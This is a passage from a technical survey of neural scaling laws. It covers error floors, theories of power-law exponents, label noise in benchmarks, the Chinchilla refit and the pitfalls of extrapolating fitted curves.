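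Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had "yet to reach" the irreducible error region in real applications. They had confirmed a floor only in toy problems, where the experimenter can choose the rule that generates the data and so can know the lowest possible error in advance. Nobody knows the lowest possible error for translation or speech, so the right-hand part of the sketch shows a reasonable expectation that had not been measured.

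In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, three of the researchers, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), estimated how much the best models still had to improve. They set targets using experts' opinions and published estimates of irreducible error, then extended the 2017 power laws to estimate how much data each target would require.

| Task | Best result at the time | Target | Projected increase in data |
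|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 3.37 nats | 2.48 nats | 100 times |
| Predicting the next character | 1.30 bits | 0.70 bits | 971 times |
| Translation | 28% of tokens wrong | 12% | 750 times |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% of characters wrong | 4% | 33 times |
| Image classification | 19.4% wrong on first guess | 5% | 81 times |

These gaps are large, so the 2017 curves were plausibly far above their floors. But the projections are probably too optimistic for language, because its targets are close to estimated lower bounds on the entropy of English and the formula has no floor. Suppose the target of 2.48 nats per word is the floor. Then only 0.89 of the 3.37 nats is reducible, and a slope of −0.066 at that point means that the reducible part has an exponent of about −0.25. A hundred times the data would lower the loss to about 2.76, roughly two-thirds of the way to the target,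 and no amount of data would lower it all the way.

### Telling a floor from a flawed model

Hestness and colleagues suggest two signs that a model has reached the error floor. One is that better architectures, more data and more computing power all fail to lower the error. But researchers could easily have missed a change that would lower it.

In the *OWLS* experiments, Chen, Tian and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on increasing amounts of speech. For several languages, including Korean, Polish and Dutch, increasing the total from about 22,000 to 180,000 hours brought little improvement. When they added another 180,000 hours from a different source, the error rates for these languages dropped sharply. Because the models stayed the same size, neither an error floor nor a lack of parameters could explain the earlier plateau.

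Chen, Tian and colleagues concluded that more data without more variety soon stops helping. The new recordings may also have been better, or closer to the test recordings, so variety may not be the whole explanation. Baidu's setup was also different, because its training and validation examples generally came from the same collection. Still, an estimate of the floor based on the first 180,000 hours would have been too high.

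A stronger test is whether different architectures level off at the same loss. Droppo and Elibol fitted curves of loss against compute for LSTMs and transformers, and the same floor of 0.306 fit both. They say this "hints" that the floor is a property of the data. They were right to be cautious, because no model had reached 0.306, and both designs used the same input and output layers, so a flaw in those layers could have affected both.

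The other sign is human error on the task, which Hestness and colleagues suggest measuring. If people work from the same input as the model, their lowest error rate is a reasonable upper bound on the irreducible error. A model that makes more mistakes than they do has therefore not reached that floor. Once it makes fewer, the comparison no longer shows how close to the floor it is.

Even the useful direction depends on measuring human error well, which is hard. In 2016 and 2017, Microsoft and IBM both measured it on the same two sets of recorded telephone calls, Switchboard (between strangers) and CallHome (between friends and relatives).

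| | Words wrong, Switchboard | Words wrong, CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's three human transcribers, after checking | 5.1% to 5.6% | 6.8% to 7.8% |
| IBM's speech recognizer | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM's recognizer was better than people on both sets by Microsoft's human error rates, but by IBM's own it was slightly worse than the best transcriber on Switchboard and much worse on CallHome. The two companies had measured human error under different conditions. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Microsoft's researchers aimed to measure the error rate of professionals doing their normal work. For IBM, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had transcribers listen to each recording three or four times before a senior colleague checked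 the result. The Baidu advice is to use people's best performance, so IBM's lower error rates are the relevant ones.

Even those figures may overestimate the floor. In IBM's test, the best transcriber's most common substitution was between "oh" and a hesitation sound, which may be due more to transcription conventions than to hearing.

The condition that people and models have the same information can also fail. Of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test, 36 also appeared in the recognizer's training data, and Saon and colleagues note that their models were very good at memorizing speech patterns. On CallHome the recognizer was at a disadvantage, because nearly all its training calls resembled Switchboard. The transcribers' lower error rate there shows that the recordings contained enough information to do better, but not that more training calls between strangers, as in Switchboard, would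 have taught the recognizer to use it.

Human performance is almost useless for estimating the irreducible loss in language modeling. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people with models on ordinary web text. People were consistently worse than even small models such as GPT-2-large, both at naming the next token and at assigning probabilities to it. Much larger models have since lowered the loss a great deal. Human performance was therefore never close to the irreducible loss, and comparing a newer model with people can't show how much its loss can still fall.

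## Why error follows a power law and what should end it

Hestness and colleagues did not explain why their slopes were so much shallower than older theory predicted. Later theories do so by assuming that there is always more to learn and that each new piece helps less than the last. They disagree about what the pieces are, and so about what happens when they run out. (Theorists usually drop the minus sign, so an exponent of 0.3 in this section means the same slope as −0.3 earlier.)

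### Filling in a smooth function

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, treat learning as filling the gaps between known points. A photograph may have thousands of pixels, but far fewer numbers, such as the angle of the light or an object's position, may be enough to describe how realistic photographs differ. The count of those numbers is the data's intrinsic dimension, d.

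Suppose the right answer varies smoothly with the d numbers. The network knows the answer at each training example and interpolates between them, so its error depends on the distance to the nearest example. Halving the gaps in every direction takes 2^d times as many examples, which means that with D examples the distance shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the network draws straight lines between examples, its answers are off by roughly the square of the distance. Near its minimum the loss grows as the square of the mistake, and so as the fourth power of the distance:

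L ∝ D^(−4/d)

With d = 12, halving the gaps takes 4,096 times the data and divides the loss by 16, which gives an exponent of 4/d, or one third. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, had already derived the same exponent for model size, since a model with more parameters can divide the data into smaller regions. By this formula, Baidu's exponent of 0.066 for words would imply about 60 dimensions. That is probably too many, because Baidu fitted its curve without a floor.

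Bahri and colleagues call this regime resolution-limited. Their variance-limited regime begins when a model of fixed size has far more data than it needs. More examples then only make the estimates of its parameters more precise, just as more flips improve an estimate of a coin's bias, and the remaining distance to the plateau shrinks as 1/D on any task. The same happens when a network becomes very wide while its data stay fixed. An exponent near 1, measured after subtracting the plateau, is therefore a sign of a bottleneck. If data and parameters both keep growing, only noise in the answers ends the power law in this theory.

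The 4/d formula worked well in experiments where one network (the teacher) labels data for another (the student), because the experimenters could set d. On standard image collections the relation was much less clear. Merging the 100 classes of an image collection into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it a lot. Both results fit the theory's claim that the exponent depends on the inputs. The variance-limited exponent of 1 held on real data, though with very small networks or very small training sets. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, a 2025 paper on chemistry models, reports exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data, and concludes that data are the main bottleneck. It infers the dimension from the exponent, so it applies the theory without testing it.

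### Learning the largest patterns first

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, count patterns instead of measuring distances. In a set of photographs, a few broad patterns account for much of the variation between pictures, and finer patterns account for less. For small color photographs and for Wikipedia text, they found that the variance of the i-th largest pattern falls roughly as i^−(1+α), with no obvious point where useful patterns stop and noise begins. A learner that has captured the first n patterns still misses the rest, so

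loss ∝ Σ_(i>n) i^−(1+α) ≈ n^−α / α

In their model, a regression on random features, the number of patterns learned depends on whichever is smaller, the number of features N or the number of training examples T. This is where the plateau comes from. If N is fixed, extra examples eventually reveal patterns that the model has no room to represent. With good regularization, and while N and T are below M, the total number of patterns in the data, the loss is close to

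L = L₀ [(1/N + 1/T)^α − (1/M)^α]

With α = 1, N = 10,000 and M = 1 million, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cuts the loss from 0.0011 to 0.0002 (in units of L₀). Another tenfold increase only cuts it to 0.00011, and with more examples it levels off at about 0.0001. Doubling the number of features would halve that level.

The power law ends when both N and T reach M. The loss then unexpectedly plunges to zero, because the model has every pattern. If the training labels contain random errors, the loss then falls as 1/T, which is still faster than before for α below 1. Simulations with 1,000 patterns matched these predictions. Maloney and colleagues noted in 2022 that no experiment on language models had shown such a change, and suggested fitting their formula to larger models to estimate M for text. Their model doesn't learn its own features, as real networks do, so its mechanism is more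 likely than its numbers to apply to them.

### Rare facts and skills

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, gets a power law from a program that only memorizes. Every example is an item with a fixed answer, and the program is right if it has met the item before. If item i turns up with probability θᵢ, the expected error after n examples is

E = Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

which adds up, over all items, the chance that the next item is i and that none of the n examples was. Many things, including words, roughly follow Zipf's law: the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^−(1+α). The exponent then takes three steps:

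1. After n examples, the program has probably met every item with a frequency above about 1/n.
2. Setting i^−(1+α) equal to 1/n puts the last of these at rank i ∝ n^(1/(1+α)).
3. The error is the combined frequency of all rarer items, which is proportional to i^−α, or n^(−α/(1+α)).

An exponent of 0.3, for example, requires α to be about 0.43. Hutter also found that the scatter between runs grows relative to the error as n increases, so a late bend in a single curve may be due to chance.

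If there are only m items, all equally common, the error falls as e^(−n/m), faster than any power law. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's items with data generated by nested rules, which give an S-shaped learning curve.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replace the items with skills, such as continuing a numbered list, which they call quanta. Models learn the most frequently used skills first. If the frequencies follow Zipf's law, the same sum as for patterns shows that a model with n skills has a loss above the floor proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size is α. If every skill needs the same number of examples, the exponent for data is α/(1+α), by Hutter's three steps.

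They first tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks and α = 0.4. The overall loss roughly followed the predicted slopes of 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data, while networks learned each subtask abruptly, which may be a source of sudden gains in ability.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, gave an exponent of 0.083 for parameters, which implies that skill frequencies fall with a slope of −1.08. The researchers then took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. That is consistent with −1.08, but also with any parameter exponent from 0.04 to 0.44.

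The model also predicts that loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters, which does not match the main measurements. Maloney and colleagues point out that Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite, and that Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained language models for longer, found equal exponents. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

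Some of the trouble may come from treating skills as independent, which *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes. The formula also simplifies by treating parameters and data as separate limits on the number of skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) modifies it so that model size and unique data limit the number jointly. Michaud and colleagues consider discreteness their riskiest assumption, since the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes instead of dropping once.

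If the list of skills ends at number K, the reducible loss is proportional to n^−α − K^−α, the same form as the formula for patterns. In both cases, running out of things to learn makes the reducible loss fall faster than a power law. So under these theories, a flattening loss curve is a sign of a bottleneck or a floor, not of a model that has learned nearly everything it can from its data.

### Predicting the exponent from text

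A more demanding test is to predict the exponent from statistics of the text before fitting any learning curve. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) did this for simple computer-written stories and Wikipedia articles in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*.

Their explanation is about how far back a model can usefully look. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β. In a training set of P tokens, chance fluctuations have a size of about P^(−1/2), and weaker correlations are lost in them. The farthest usable token is therefore at a distance

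n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

Looking farther back makes the next token more predictable. With n tokens of context, its entropy exceeds the limiting value H∞ by an amount proportional to n^−γ. Substituting n* for n gives

L − H∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The floor, H∞, is the uncertainty that remains with unlimited context.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of correlations, β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Decay of entropy, γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
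| Predicted exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Growth of usable context with ten times the data | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |
| Fall in reducible loss with ten times the data | 35% | 28% |

The learning curves of transformers trained from scratch on each collection agreed with the predicted exponents, over most of the range on TinyStories and all of it on WikiText. This is the best quantitative success of any theory here, with two reservations. The researchers couldn't feasibly count long contexts directly, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models, although several architectures gave consistent values. The usable context also reached only a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of over 100,000.

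The Wikipedia text also suggests that a trend could bend without a bottleneck or a floor. Correlations in the text follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond. Cagnetta and colleagues used the first because their training sets were too small to reach the second. If the theory holds, enough additional data would carry a model past 32 tokens and change the exponent. Small runs would not reveal this change in advance, but measuring the correlations in the text might.

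This account may be closer to the Zipf theories than it looks. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) shows that, under explicit assumptions, Zipf's law leads to power-law growth in vocabulary, then to power-law growth in the entropy of text, and finally to a neural scaling law. It does not explain why the entropy of language behaves this way.

### What makes up a floor

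Some of a floor is real unpredictability, but how much depends on what the model can see. A language model limited to n tokens of context can't get below the entropy for that context, which is higher than H∞. With the TinyStories value of γ, doubling the context removes about 20% of the difference. Much of what looks like randomness to one model is thus information missing from its input. (Putting a number on the floor for text is a separate problem, of curve fitting.)

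Wrong labels in the test set also raise the floor. If someone flips 6% of the labels at random in a two-class test, a classifier that is always right about the pictures will have an error of 6%, and the lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.23 nats. Random mistakes in the *training* labels should matter less, since their effect shrinks as 1/T in the model of Maloney and colleagues. This may not hold for real networks, because the translation curves of Bansal and colleagues levelled off higher with random noise.

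ImageNet, the source of Baidu's pictures, shows how uncertain this part of the floor can be. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and asked people to check them, who confirmed errors in 2,916 of the 50,000 validation images, or about 6%. That is a lower bound, because the algorithm can miss errors. A survey of such work, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), estimates the rate at about 20%.

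The answer depends partly on what counts as an error. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators relabelled the images in 625 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. About 5% of the images matched no class, and roughly 40% matched several, so even a correct label for them was incomplete. Error rates also differ between subjects. For *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), researchers working with ecologists checked 13,450 images, mostly of wild animals, and found that 12% of the labels were wrong, including more than 90% in some classes.

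In 2019, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos set a target of 5% error for image classification. If 6% of test labels are wrong, a classifier that always named the right object would miss that target. A worse one might reach it, because large models tend to reproduce systematic labelling mistakes, which the test counts as correct answers. Measured error can therefore fall below the share of wrong labels, but past that point a lower error may no longer mean better recognition.

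Wrong labels matter most when error is near its floor, because they are concentrated among the images that models fail on. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard are wrong. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of difficult images, about half of them from ImageNet. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) finds that ImageNet's label errors carry over into test sets derived from it.

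### A problem with a known floor

When noise has destroyed part of the input, researchers can sometimes calculate the error floor exactly. Klug and Heckel (2023) did so for a simple program that removes noise, in *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction*. In their simulation, a fixed rule spreads each signal of 10 numbers over 1,000 measurements. The signal's numbers have variance 1, and every measurement also contains random noise with variance σ².

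A program that knew the rule would keep the 10 directions that can contain signal, discard the other 990, and shrink the result slightly to allow for noise. Its average squared error would be

σ² / (1 + σ²)

For σ² = 0.25, this error is 0.2. More training can't lower it, because nothing distinguishes noise within those 10 directions from signal. A program that has to learn the directions from N examples makes an additional error, which falls approximately as a power of N.

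The resulting curve has all three regions that Hestness and colleagues sketched. With too few examples, the program can't find the directions. As the number of examples grows, the error falls roughly as a power law and then flattens at the calculated floor. The slope of the power-law region changes with the amount of noise.

Klug and Heckel found similar flattening in real networks. They trained U-Nets, a standard image-processing design, to remove noise from photographs, using 100 to 100,000 training pictures and the best network size for each amount. Up to about 6,000 pictures, ten times the data cut the squared error by roughly 8%. Beyond that, the same increase cut it by only about 3%. Larger U-Nets did not help at 10,000 or 30,000 pictures, and neither did a more varied set. In networks that reconstruct brain scans from incomplete measurements, improvement slowed even earlier, after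 about 2,500 images.

These checks make it unlikely that the U-Nets were short of parameters or varied training pictures, but their error had still not reached the floor. A transformer called SwinIR removed noise better after training on the same pictures, though its curve flattened in much the same way. Klug and Heckel estimate that a U-Net would need about 150 million pictures to match SwinIR's best result, even if its progress slowed no further.

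In *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, Rosenfeld (2021) found that error can level off above zero even when zero error is possible. He trained a teacher network on part of an image dataset and had it label the rest, then trained students of seven sizes on those labels. The labels contained no noise relative to the teacher, and the four largest students were big enough to copy it perfectly. Yet the error levelled off as the training set grew, and also as the students grew, even before they reached the teacher's size. The plateau came from a weakness in how the students learned, and Rosenfeld concluded that the errors that dominate deep learning are very far above the lowest possible error.

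## Estimating the floor from runs that have not reached it

For translation, speech or ordinary text, nobody can calculate the floor as Klug and Heckel did for their simulated noise, so researchers estimate it from the constant term in a fitted formula. The estimate depends on the choice of formula and on a slight bend in the curve from runs that are still well above the floor.

### A bend too slight to notice

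Suppose the true curve for a family of language models is

L = 1.7 + C^(−0.15)

where C is compute in multiples of the smallest run. A developer trains models at C = 1, 10 and 100 and measures losses of 2.700, 2.408 and 2.201. A pure power law through the two ends has an exponent of −0.044 and puts the middle loss at 2.438, which is 1.2% too high. A straight line fitted to all three points on log-log axes misses the middle one by only 0.8%, and most people would call the points straight. Extending the power law through the two ends gives:

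| Compute | True loss | Pure power law | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 1.99 | −3% |
| 10,000 | 1.95 | 1.79 | −8% |
| 100,000 | 1.88 | 1.62 | −14% |

The forecast drops below the floor of 1.7 at about C = 34,000, and nothing in the three runs warns of it.

Adding a constant to the formula helps only if the runs can determine its value. Each curve in the next table has a different assumed floor but passes exactly through the first and last losses.

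| Assumed floor | Miss at C = 10 | Predicted loss at C = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.62 |
| 1.0 | 0.9% | 1.71 |
| 1.6 | 0.2% | 1.84 |
| 1.7 (true) | 0 | 1.88 |
| 1.8 | 0.3% | 1.92 |

An error of 0.01 in the middle loss, about 0.4%, is enough to make a floor of 1.6 or 1.8 fit as well as the true one. Those two curves end up only 0.08 apart in loss, but they differ much more in the compute they predict. With a floor of 1.6, the predicted loss reaches 1.92 at about C = 12,400, one-eighth of the compute needed with a floor of 1.8.

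A wider range of runs is the best remedy. A fourth model at C = 1,000 would differ from the pure power law by 3%, and would double the gap between the curves with floors of 1.6 and 1.8, to about 1.1%. But it would take nine times as much compute as the first three together.

### Formulas with and without a floor

Fitting a constant is an old idea. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, trace the power law plus a constant back to a 1994 paper by Cortes and colleagues on neural networks. What Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, added was a single formula for all three regions of the curve that depends on the number of parameters N and the amount of data D together:

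e = D^(−α) + b·N^(−β) + c

ε = ε₀ · e / √(e² + η²)

Here ε₀ is the error of a model that guesses. When data or parameters are very scarce, e is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1, and the error stays at the guessing level. As both grow, e shrinks well below η and the error becomes roughly ε₀e/η, which is the sum of two power laws and a floor of ε₀c/η. The constant η determines where the error starts to fall from the guessing level. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose this shape for the transition purely for convenience.

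They then tested the formula on models larger than any they had used to fit it. For ImageNet, they fitted it to ResNets with at most a sixteenth of the full 25.5 million parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the training images, and predicted the error of every larger combination of model and dataset. The predictions were off by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. For WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million words, the average was 0.5% and the standard deviation 1.7%. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel in these averages, so the standard deviations better indicate the typical size of an error. The method failed when the small models did little better than guessing, or when there were fewer runs than constants in the formula.

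Rosenfeld and colleagues kept the learning rate and other settings fixed at every size, to avoid a search that would take a lot of compute at large scale. The Baidu experiments had shown that fixed settings can bend a curve upwards, so part of any floor fitted this way may come from poor tuning.

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published language-model laws with no floor at all:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

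L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Each law applies when the resource in it is the only one in short supply. C is in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each), and the third law assumes that the developer divides compute between model size and data in the best way. The researchers saw no sign of a bend at the largest scales they tested. They also wrote that the trends must level off eventually, because text is partly unpredictable, and they worked out a scale by which their own laws have to fail:

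1. By their fits, a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a bigger model. Ten times the compute calls for only about 1.8 times as many tokens.
2. Putting that slow growth in data into L(D) gives the lowest loss that the data allow at each budget. This limit falls roughly as C^(−0.03).
3. The compute law falls faster, as C^(−0.05), so the two lines cross. Beyond the crossing, the compute law predicts a loss that the data law rules out.

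"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" puts the crossing at about 10⁴ petaflop-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 1.7 nats per token, and says these values could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The rounded constants printed in the paper illustrate this uncertainty, since with them the lines cross nearer to 10⁵ petaflop-days, at about 1.5 nats. The paper also conjectures that the crossing marks the point where a transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the floor.

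Kaplan and colleagues thought the crossing was still many orders of magnitude away. Within two years, DeepMind had trained its Gopher model with 5.76 × 10²³ operations, or about 6,700 petaflop-days, which is close to the Kaplan group's central estimate for the crossing. The contradiction never stopped models from improving, because it depended on the data growing slowly, and developers soon learned to use much more data for the same compute.

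Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues restored the constant. They argued that plots of loss against compute are best for separating the floor from the reducible loss. A plot against model size is harder to interpret because every model has to train until it stops improving.

As with Baidu's fits without a floor, leaving out the constant probably made Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 too small. In the example with a floor of 1.7, fitting a pure power law gives an exponent of 0.044, although the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.15.

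### The Chinchilla formula and its refit

The best-known estimate of a floor for text comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 transformers at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The constant E is the loss of an ideal predictor and should equal the entropy of the text. The second term is the added loss from limited model size, and the third is the added loss from limited training. They found the five constants by minimizing the differences between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, using a penalty that reduces the influence of outliers. They started the search from a grid of initial guesses and kept the best result.

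Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They trained Chinchilla on this principle, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute. They attribute much of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, however short, which made training on less data look worse than it was. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) lists later explanations, including that Kaplan's team did not count the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers).

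Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. The original data were not public, so these researchers at Epoch AI recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. The same formula then gave different constants:

| Constant | Original | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (floor) | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
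| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The original search stopped too early because the DeepMind team averaged the penalty over the runs instead of adding it up, and the smaller number triggered the software's stopping rule. One of the lead authors later confirmed this. The same mistake made the result look far too certain. The original paper gives a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that links the best model size to compute, but Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

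The new constants fit the recovered runs significantly better than the original constants do. The two sets predict almost the same loss for a model with 1 billion parameters, but their predictions differ more as models grow. The next table shows the loss each set predicts for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, refitted constants | Difference |
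|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.530 | 2.530 | 0.000 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.106 | 2.131 | 0.025 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 | 0.053 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.750 | 1.848 | 0.098 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.124 |

With 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute, the original constants predict that loss will fall by 0.171, and the refitted ones by 0.126, about a quarter less. Both forecasts are far from the floorless compute law of Kaplan and colleagues, which gives about 1.08 nats for the same budget. (They used different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens, but that cannot account for most of such a gap.)

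The refit matches the runs better and removes a conflict with two other estimates of the best model size by Hoffmann's team. Those estimates did not use the formula, and both pointed to about 20 tokens per parameter. For Gopher's compute budget, the original constants give a best size of 40 billion parameters, while the refitted constants give about 72 billion, almost exactly the size of Chinchilla.

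Even rounding matters in these fits. The published paper gives β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which raises the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens.

The standard error of 0.03 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.76 to 1.88 for the refitted floor, but only if the formula has the right shape, and there are some signs that it doesn't. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with very few tokens per parameter, whose losses the formula fitted badly. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the relation between compute and the best model size curves slightly, which the formula cannot reproduce.

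E may not be a property of text alone. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right. It defines E as the entropy of the process that produced the data, but finds a higher E for diffusion models than for ordinary language models. A limit set by the text alone would be the same for both, so at least one of the values must partly reflect the models or how researchers measure their loss.

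Developers can use the formula to plan a training run without knowing the floor. E is the same for every combination of N and D, so it drops out of the calculation of the best model size. This helps explain how *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* can find the advice on model size robust even though the estimated floor changed by 0.12. Forecasts of the loss itself still depend on E, so an error in the estimated floor affects them.

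### Many curves for the same runs

The Chinchilla mistake was a software error, but a perfect search would not have removed all the uncertainty. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* that very different curves can fit the same runs almost equally well. In an artificial data set, they found two curves with fitting penalties within 1% of the lowest possible value. At 300 times the largest training compute, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

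They repeated the exercise on four sets of real training runs, including Epoch AI's reconstruction of the Chinchilla data and runs from Meta's Llama 3. For each set, they ran the standard search and then looked for other curves that fitted at least as well as the one it found. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

Part of that range comes from poor searching. The standard search ended with a penalty 2% to 180% above the minimum, and for Llama 3 a coarser grid of starting points did better than a finer one. But the artificial example shows that a wide range can remain even when the search nearly reaches the minimum. The factors are also large because the curves are so flat at that distance that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

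Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the whole range of forecasts. Their algorithm divides the possible values of the constants into boxes, calculates the best fit that each box could contain, and discards the boxes where even that fit is not good enough. The remaining boxes give guaranteed upper and lower limits on the forecast, for a chosen tolerance. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) uses a probability distribution over curves instead of relying on a single curve. Neither method helps if the chosen family of formulas does not include the shape of the true curve.

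### Curves that change slope

So far every formula has assumed that the reducible loss keeps the same exponent forever. Some measured curves don't. Error can start to fall suddenly after a long flat stretch, and it can even fall, rise and fall again as models grow, a pattern known as double descent. Caballero and colleagues borrowed a more flexible formula from astrophysics, the smoothly broken power law. With one break it is

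y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

where y is the loss or error and x is the resource. The constants have these roles:

- a is the limit that y approaches as x grows without end.
- b sets the height of the curve.
- c₀ is the slope before the break, without its minus sign.
- c₁ is the change in slope, so the slope after the break is c₀ + c₁.
- d₁ is the value of x at which the break occurs.
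- f₁ is the width of the break. A small value makes it sharp.

Well before the break, x/d₁ is tiny, the bracket is close to 1, and the formula reduces to an ordinary power law with a floor. Well after it, the bracket is close to (x/d₁)^(1/f₁), so the last factor is close to (x/d₁)^(−c₁). Each further break adds another factor of the same form.

With enough breaks, this formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for it. It should be judged by how well it predicts runs it was not fitted to. Caballero and colleagues set aside the largest of the runs available for fitting and chose the number of breaks that gave the best predictions for them.

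How early a break becomes visible depends on its width, which f₁ controls. If a break at x = 1,000 increases the slope by 0.2 and f₁ is 1, the reducible loss at x = 100 is already 1.9% below the old trend, which careful measurement might detect. If f₁ is 0.1 instead, the difference at x = 100 is about two parts in a trillion, too small for any experiment to distinguish from noise, and even at x = 500 it is only 0.002%. Yet in both cases the reducible loss at x = 100,000 is about 60% below the old trend.

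Caballero and colleagues measured this limit by training a small transformer to add four-digit numbers. They trained it more than 1,000 times at each data size to average out differences between runs. The slope became steeper at about 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only if the fitted points went up to at least 720. They then repeated the fit on an artificial curve with no noise, and the fitted points still had to extend to the break at 415. They conclude that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the largest run.

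The same holds for a change that would slow progress. A constant fitted before the break describes where the current trend is heading, but the trend may end before it gets there. Only information from outside the curve could help, and one possible source is the correlations between distant words that Cagnetta and colleagues measured in text.

### Breaks in several resources at once

A broken power law has one resource on its horizontal axis, whereas a developer chooses parameters, tokens and training settings together. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, published in May, extend the formula to several resources. Its basic component, for parameters N and tokens D with one break, is

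K = b·N^(−p)·D^(−q) · (1 + (N^r·D^s/d)^(1/f))^(−f)

On log-log axes this is two planes joined by a smooth fold, which the paper calls a hyperbreak. The fold lies where N^r·D^s = d, so the number of tokens at which it occurs depends on the number of parameters. If r and s are equal, a model with ten times the parameters reaches the fold with a tenth of the tokens. A researcher who varied only the data, at a single model size, would locate the break correctly only for that size.

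The full law combines this component with others:

- A separate term for each resource describes the plateau that appears when that resource is the bottleneck.
- A constant gives the floor when nothing is in short supply.
- Upper limits keep the predicted error from exceeding that of guessing.
- Opposing terms let error rise again through overfitting (memorizing the training data) or through a learning rate that is too high.

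The last group matters for forecasts because the loss predicted by the Chinchilla formula can only fall as N or D grows, so the formula cannot describe a run whose loss would rise with more training.

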